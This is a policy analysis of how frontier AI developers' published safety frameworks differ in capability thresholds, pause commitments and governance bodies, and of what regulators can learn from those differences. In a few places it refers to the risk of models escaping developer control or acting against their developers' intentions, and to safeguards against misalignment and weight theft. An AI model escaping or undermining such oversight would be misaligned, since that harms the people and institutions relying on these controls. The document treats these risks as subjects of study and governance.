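# Why AI developers' safety frameworks differ: policy choice, signaling or competition, and what regulators can learn

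## What safety frameworks are and why their differences are disputed

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mostly that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. The companies that write frameworks are mainly frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A framework typically describes which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them, what protections it will add if it finds them, when it would stop, and who decides.

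No law required safety frameworks when the first ones appeared in 2023, and companies still choose most of the terms themselves. These terms differ a good deal, and observers disagree about whether the differences come from considered judgments about risk, a wish to impress particular audiences, or pressure from rivals. The answer affects what a government can sensibly copy.

### How a framework works

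The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the central device of safety frameworks as an if-then commitment, in which the developer commits to taking certain measures if a model is found to have a certain ability. The level of ability that triggers the measures is called a capability threshold.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), is a simple example. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic promises AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted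 users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

Someone then has to approve the risk assessment. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. They pass the decision on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In discussions of frameworks, a "governance body" can be any officer, committee, board or trust responsible for approving, reviewing or blocking decisions.

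Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without knowing for certain that its models needed them, even though the rule looks mechanical on paper. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too.

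Other companies' frameworks share the general plan but not all of its parts. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found safeguards on release and some form of accountability in all twelve, but capability thresholds in only nine (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack them) and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies that set a threshold for the same danger may measure it differently. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind asks whether the help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

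### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year. Anthropic modeled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the standards for handling dangerous biological materials. It defined the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank, to fill in once it understood them better. The framework also contained a pause commitment, a promise to halt training or release until the required safeguards were in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such frameworks, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the framework.

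Anthropic hoped that rivals would follow, in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18, describing it as a living document for tracking and protecting against catastrophic risks. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging both. That may be right, but the order of publication doesn't prove it, because METR was promoting the idea to the whole field and the British government was asking for something similar.

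Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments on safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

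But the signatories did not agree on where the thresholds should lie. Each company could set its own, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and could define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Governments had no common standard either. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to start developing one. The Seoul commitments were therefore bound to produce some variation, whatever the companies' motives. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI governance researcher, welcomed the commitments but added that thresholds would need to be interoperable across companies and countries.

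Companies took time to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with one in September 2024. By December 2025, METR counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu.

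The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, still found no published framework at Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba or DeepSeek in mid-2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes separate pledges by 17 Chinese developers in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. Even so, comparing only published frameworks leaves out several important developers.

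The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, five of them from 2026. Any explanation of why frameworks differ therefore has to cover changes within one company over time as well as differences between companies.

### Three readings of the differences

Taken at face value, the frameworks are policy alternatives. Nobody yet knows the best way to test for dangerous abilities or how much protection is enough, so careful people at different companies could reach different answers. Call this designed variation: differences that developers chose for stated reasons about risk and that they revise on evidence. METR leans this way when it writes that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". Microsoft, for example, uses qualitative thresholds and gives a reason, namely that they offer flexibility while the science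 is young. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Companies do sometimes revise their terms after experience. In the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its policy, the company reports finishing one round of tests three days late in the first year, says the delay produced better tests, and explains that it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. (A skeptic would point out that the longer interval is also less work.)

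Customers, investors, employees and officials deciding whether to regulate also read a company's framework. Strategic signaling means adopting terms to influence what these readers believe about the company. Those beliefs may well be true, but the terms don't necessarily give readers grounds for them. A costly signal does give grounds, because a company without the claimed quality would find it too expensive to copy. Holding back a finished model while rivals sell theirs costs a company a great deal, while promising tests it would run anyway costs nothing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats stated commitments as only one kind of signal and warns that outsiders may struggle to judge their credibility, because the companies' work is so hard to evaluate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, concluded that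 leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

Still others attribute the terms to competition. In a race to the bottom, companies successively weaken their terms because each fears losing ground to less restricted rivals. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe how this could happen. Outsiders can't easily compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can adopt a looser one and still claim to be doing much the same as its competitors. Stricter companies then come under pressure to match it. Anthropic itself warns in the RSP that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some frameworks now include a competitor clause,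 which makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

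These readings can all be right about different clauses of one document. Anthropic's RSP has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers noticed that the wording could mean two things, and Anthropic rewrote it in April 2026, as one would expect if the variation were designed. Anthropic also writes in the policy that it wants outside reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and its own employees, so that clause is openly a signal. An appendix contains commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Even one clause can be hard to classify. That appendix could be a concession to rivals, or a reasoned response to the problem that one company's restraint may achieve little alone.

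### Four questions that separate them

If companies designed the differences between their frameworks, there should be an explanation of why each threshold sits where it does, and changes should follow new findings rather than a rival's launch. Anterola and colleagues judge that developers set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. They cite cyberattacks, which Anthropic once listed as needing a threshold and then dropped without resolving the matter, while OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. But a missing explanation is weak evidence of a bad motive, since a company may have reasons that it keeps private.

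A safety commitment demands almost nothing of a developer while its threshold lies well beyond what current models can do. It becomes informative when a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic says that it managed the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the measures for higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. Its record at ASL-3 is some evidence of good faith, but much weaker evidence of what it or any other company would do when safeguards are much harder to implement.

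Four developers have softened their pause pledges. One company's change may have led others to follow, or each may have reacted separately to the same conditions. Anthropic attributes its change partly to ambiguous test results and an anti-regulatory political climate, and its American competitors worked in that climate too. The order of events and the companies' stated reasons would help to separate the two explanations, as would cases where a company kept its terms after a rival loosened its own.

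Regulators can learn from the variety among frameworks only if they can see which terms worked. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, with little public information and no standardized audits. The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the added harm, so the same model could cross one and not the other, as Anterola and colleagues note. If comparison is difficult enough, regulators would learn very little even from sincere and well-reasoned differences.

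### What a legislator has at stake

Legislators have begun to write these frameworks into law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. New York has passed a similar act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for frameworks. Zhang and colleagues see the jurisdictions converging and recommend that China require frameworks too. However, the jurisdictions are converging mainly on the kind of document. The California law asks developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are. Laws written this way preserve the differences between companies' frameworks, whatever caused them.

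How regulators should respond depends on why the frameworks differ. If they differ by design, regulators would have a reason to leave companies room to vary and to collect the results. If the terms are mostly signals, the priority is checking whether companies do what they wrote and penalizing those that don't. A race to the bottom calls for a common minimum, because a company that is strict alone would fall behind. Misjudging the cause could do harm. A minimum set too early might write one company's guess into law, and if companies are in a race, their terms would get weaker while a regulator waited for results.

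OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the RSP. A legislator has to know which of a company's documents the law covers before relying on the promises in any of them.

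## How the frameworks differ on thresholds, pauses and governance bodies

### The versions in force

Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, and the newest version of the RSP there is still 3.4, from July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. In July, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page that lists the versions, showed none later than 3.1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model against the "tracked" levels that version 3.1 introduced, so that version was probably still in use.

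Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, has two levels for each danger. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. Critical means that it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, after concluding that its coming Astra model might already be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which still refers to the existing framework.

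Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices for training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes safeguards from research to release but doesn't replace the framework. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so Version 2 remains in force, although OpenAI's practices have changed since then.

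METR's December 2025 compilation is the best side-by-side record for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere. Any of these companies may have changed its terms since then, as Anthropic and Google have.

### Biological weapons

The companies define the harm they are trying to prevent differently. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for regulators, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and deals with legal definitions elsewhere.

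To set a threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a person and what a model would let that person do. Anthropic's has basic technical training, and the model must "significantly help" with both getting a weapon and deploying it. OpenAI's is a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, and the model must provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. That is OpenAI's High level. The two descriptions are close. Read literally, though, a model that helped someone make a weapon but not spread it could cross OpenAI's line and not Anthropic's. (In practice OpenAI tests for the whole sequence, in five stages from the idea to the release of the agent.)

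Google instead bases its critical level on expected harm. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so Google must estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be. Two analysts who agreed about a model's abilities could still disagree about whether it had reached the critical level. In April 2026 Google added a lower, tracked level for models that create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm".

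As METR recorded it, Meta's test starts from threat scenarios, such as a small cell of people with low or moderate skills who become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, while the high and moderate levels depend on how much help it gives. On a natural reading, a model could greatly help an attacker and still fall short of the critical level if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

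The other three companies fix their point of comparison in the past. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher biological threshold, with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines don't change when competitors release new models. If a rival releases a model that gives novices dangerous help, OpenAI's next model would count as just as dangerous under OpenAI's framework, but might count as less dangerous under Meta's. However, Google and OpenAI both consider rivals' models later, when they judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. So the companies differ partly in the stage at which they count marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose.

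xAI relies more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score has a real advantage over a phrase like "meaningful assistance", since anyone with the same questions and access to the model can check it. However, the score only stands in for what an attacker could do, which is the weakness that Anthropic found in its own quick biology tests. xAI also introduces its thresholds and metrics, in the passage that METR quotes, as ones that it "may utilize". It is hard to tell from this how far a bad score would bind the company.

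Companies also use the same label for different levels of capability. Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical, and its critical level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would probably rate the same model High, because its Critical level requires either a highly dangerous novel threat or a model that can complete the whole process without human intervention. A law that referred to "critical" models without defining the term would cover different models at the two companies.

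Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks resemble ordinary product safety policies more than attempts to find the point at which a model could help kill thousands of people, so they may not belong in the same comparison as the others. METR notes that both emphasize risks in particular domains and not only catastrophes. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. NVIDIA sorts its models by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

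However a threshold is worded, people have to decide whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance which results would suggest a crossing. It can follow these with slower work such as laboratory studies, but it bases the final judgment on all the evidence. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before the critical level. If a model reaches one and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 and now structures its recommendations around arguments for safety. It acknowledges a drawback of this approach, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

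The frameworks differ most sharply at the next level up. Anthropic's higher threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector".

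These dangers are broadly similar, but anyone who compared only the thresholds would miss that the two companies promise quite different responses. Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and will send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Automated AI research

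Companies track a model's ability to do AI research because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating.

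In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81. This standard is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic compares the new rate both with what it would expect without significant contributions from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models.

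Anthropic revised this threshold again in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls because something else is slowing it down. The company wants to catch the start of self-reinforcing improvement, and a steady overall rate suggests that this hasn't started yet. The reasoning is coherent, but AI could take over a great deal of the research without meeting this part of the definition. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

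OpenAI again has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

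On this measure, OpenAI sets its Critical level at five times the baseline speed of progress, and Anthropic sets its threshold at two times. The baselines aren't quite the same, because OpenAI uses 2024 and Anthropic uses the best period without much help from AI. Still, a company whose models had tripled the speed of its progress might well have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Google gives no figure. Its lower level applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". By that wording, a model reaches the level only once the acceleration has happened. The higher level applies when a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. ("Any team" could mean every team or just one of them, which is a large difference.)

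Several companies have no such threshold. In METR's list of the dangers each framework covers, Meta has only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and G42 has only biological threats and cyberattacks. Amazon lists automated AI research separately, Microsoft includes it under advanced autonomy, and xAI has a broader category for loss of control. When one developer covers a danger and another omits it, the omission matters more than any difference in their wording.

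Many of the measures Google and Anthropic attach to this threshold address the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Google grades security on a scale from RAND, a research institute. For its biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds, it recommends "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as an increase. Google recommends level 3 once AI is substantially accelerating research and level 4 once it can automate a team's work, but says the whole field must adopt level 4.

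Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also include security at roughly RAND's level 4, but it says it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and a risk report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. These are substantial undertakings, but none of them would by itself stop anything.

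### What would make a company stop

METR checked whether each framework set conditions for halting release and whether it set conditions for halting development. In December 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, those of Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere's had neither.

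The rest of METR's count is similarly mixed. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights, nine said when or how often to run tests, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. The count doesn't show how demanding each term is, which is clearer from the wording. Anthropic has also replaced its pause commitment with narrower terms since METR made the count.

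| Framework | What triggers a stop | What would stop | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model crosses the AI research threshold, and either Anthropic clearly leads or all rivals at that level have strong safety measures | Development and release, as needed | "will delay"; in other cases, "would strongly consider pausing" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: safeguards are not yet sufficient | Release | "do not deploy" |
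| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical: OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | Development | "halt further development" |
| Google, version 3.1 | The risk left after safeguards is not acceptable | Release, and for some dangers high-risk internal use | "take place only after" |
| Meta, 2025 text from METR | A model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | "will stop development" |
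| xAI, 2025 text from METR | Conditions for halting release only | Release | thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |

Of the current frameworks, OpenAI's has the plainest wording on halting, but the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them is quicker than putting them in place. The framework also says that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development, so the sensible reading is that work stops until the standard exists and then continues under it. But OpenAI writes the standard, so the halt could be short if the company had prepared one in advance.

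OpenAI's strongest commitment, the promise to halt development at Critical, is also missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators. In that document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and says it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. OpenAI names the document as its framework under California's law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

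Anthropic also uses "will", but only in narrow circumstances. Both situations in which it promises to delay require a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold, so no biological capability triggers a promised delay, however dangerous it is. If Anthropic is in the lead, the delay ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant. If its rivals have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it believes it has matched them. If a single competitor has adopted a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but no delay. It can pause in any other case and says it would strongly consider doing so, but an outsider couldn't call it a breach if Anthropic considered a pause and carried on.

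Google's terms work mainly as a gate before release. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires acceptable safeguards only for external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". It gives a reason: background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk that its own staff would misuse a model for these purposes. For AI research and misalignment, where the worry is that a model might act against its developer's intentions, the gate also covers high-risk internal use. That is the kind of difference one would expect from a company that had thought about who could do the harm and where. (Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the relevant governance function accepts the risk.)

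For training, Google makes adequate security a condition for further development. It can meet this condition by applying the recommended security level, finding that existing protections match those on similar models, or deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google's framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt.

Meta's 2025 wording is about as firm as OpenAI's, but its conditions for stopping work are harder to meet. The model must reach a threshold that depends on whether it *uniquely* enables an attack, and Meta must then find that it cannot mitigate the risk. A company confident in its safeguards would rarely expect to meet both conditions. This may be reasonable, since there is little point in stopping work on a model that the company can make safe, but the decision then depends heavily on Meta's assessment of its own safeguards.

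The companies also treat internal use differently, which matters because staff may work with a powerful model for months before anyone else sees it. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High for cyberattacks. Google requires approval before high-risk internal use. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but the company can publish its analysis later, within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed before.

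### Who decides, and who can say no

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who shares the final decision with the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of violations. The RSP does not state who appoints the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

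The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision only after it is made. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, both must approve the risk report, so either could block the decision. The strongest outside check therefore applies to the argument that would most tempt a company under competitive pressure. The RSP does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they also control whether the board and the Trust have a veto.

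Version 3.2, from April 2026, also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust only advises on changes to the RSP itself, which the chief executive and the officer propose and the board approves.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions needed within the group. An adviser who recommended holding back a profitable model would therefore depend on the same leadership for reappointment.

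At OpenAI, the board is the check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power to block is broader than the one Anthropic's board and Trust have under the RSP, because it doesn't depend on the kind of argument the company has used. But it has an effect only if the board acts, whereas at Anthropic, where the exception applies, the decision can't go ahead until the board and the Trust agree.

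Google reveals the least about who makes decisions. It repeatedly assigns them to "the appropriate governance function", and its short section on governance describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation but names no officer, council or committee. An outsider can't tell from version 3.1 of the framework who would approve the release of a model that had reached a critical level, who appoints that person or body, or whether anyone could overrule them. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, including Google's, so the term covers even arrangements this vague.

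Some of these differences follow from how the companies are organized. OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of its structure. The legal provider of OpenAI's models in the European Union is a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, so that subsidiary's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. A different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the California law. Google is a large company whose compliance departments long predate its framework, which may be why the framework refers to existing reviews and creates no new office. Anthropic could give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role only because the trust already existed.

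Corporate form explains less about what these bodies can do. Any company could appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer or a Safety Advisory Group and let them block a release. Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers by amending the RSP, and could have given it a veto over every risk report in the same way. OpenAI chose to let its leadership act without the advisory group. So the existence of a trust or foundation is weak evidence of why a company wrote its framework as it did, and the powers the company gave it are better evidence.

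A governance body with clear powers still depends on the staff who prepare its assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Safety Advisory Group would have the same formal role either way, but the quality of its recommendations depends on the assessments it receives.

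## The case that the differences are deliberate policy alternatives

### Frameworks as prototypes of law

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to define safety frameworks and argue for them in public. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he wrote that he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, because nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. He hoped companies would publish their own commitments, try to keep them and find out which were practical, so that legislators could then build on the ones that had worked.

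Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. To test for this, a developer could run a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute for the weapon. It could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn where advice matters most, or simply give the model an exam. These methods differ enormously in cost and in how much they reveal, and every number in the example could reasonably be higher or lower, so two careful companies could easily end up with different frameworks.

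Karnofsky expected one or two years of voluntary commitments, followed by formal standards and outside audits. He thought regulation might come in about two years, based on commitments that had "proven practical to implement". California's law took effect only 16 months after he wrote, while outside audits, which he expected to come first, are still limited.

In a December 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky argued that companies should develop risk policies the way they develop products, by releasing them early and improving them. He didn't claim that this would be enough. He warned that many current tests could look "ill-conceived" within a year or two, and that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He wanted governments eventually to regulate developers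 more strictly than the companies would regulate themselves. His argument therefore requires companies to try sincerely for long enough to produce useful lessons, but not to stay public-spirited forever.

Anthropic similarly wanted risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and after the first year it wrote that it hoped other companies would draw on its example. At least some ideas did spread between companies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track.

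### What the theory of policy experiments adds

The idea of learning from varied rules is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone opening an ice plant to get a license, which the state could refuse if the area didn't need another plant. Brandeis thought the state should be free to try the law, though he didn't claim to know that restricting new capacity was good economics. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," he wrote of a broader version of the policy. He argued that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

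AI developers share the ignorance that Brandeis described, but they can't confine the risk. A failed policy in Oklahoma would have made Oklahomans pay too much for ice, whereas a company that sets its threshold for biological weapons too high could harm people anywhere. This difference has mattered more since September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, than it did in 2024, when Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the danger in his example. The laboratory argument is therefore strongest for the early years of safety frameworks and gets weaker as models improve.

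Economists have also questioned whether governments that are free to experiment would do so enough. A government that tries a new policy takes a risk, while its neighbors can wait and copy a success. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, modeled how this discourages politicians who want to keep their jobs from experimenting. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, modeled governments that could learn from one another's experiments. They typically experimented too little, especially when their circumstances were similar, because they could then learn more from a neighbor's results. But he also found that when there are several new policies to try, a government may learn more by trying one that its neighbor isn't trying, so the wish to learn from others can produce variety.

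That variety may still be the wrong kind. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015) models which policies governments would choose to experiment with. Two districts prefer policies that lie a distance *h* apart on a line. Each district picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment, which has probability *p* of succeeding and making the policy more valuable. After seeing both results, each district keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbor's. The further its final policy is from the one it prefers, the greater its loss.

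Copying is most useful to a district when its own experiment fails and its neighbor's succeeds. If each experiment succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), or one in four when *p* is a half. To get the most out of both experiments, each district should therefore move its policy part of the way toward its neighbor's preference, so that a success is worth copying. If a district's loss grows with the square of the distance between a policy and its preference, and the districts aren't too far apart, the best move is *p*(1 − *p*) × *h*, where *h* is the gap between their preferences. When *p* is a half, each district would move a quarter of the gap, leaving the two experiments half as far apart as the preferences.

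Districts that look after only themselves do the opposite. If one offers an attractive policy, its neighbor may skip its own experiment and wait to copy. To keep the other experimenting, each district moves its policy further away, even beyond the one it likes best. Districts that are more alike move further apart.

Little evidence suggests that AI companies deliberately make their frameworks hard to copy, and Anthropic says it wants the opposite. But in an article for Stanford's business school (Andrews 2015), Callander described a milder version of the problem, in which a state that gains nothing from its neighbors' learning will choose "a policy that fits me perfectly". AI companies do something like this when they define thresholds by their own staff and products. OpenAI measures progress by the step from o1 to o3, and Anthropic asks whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers.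 Another developer would have trouble using either result.

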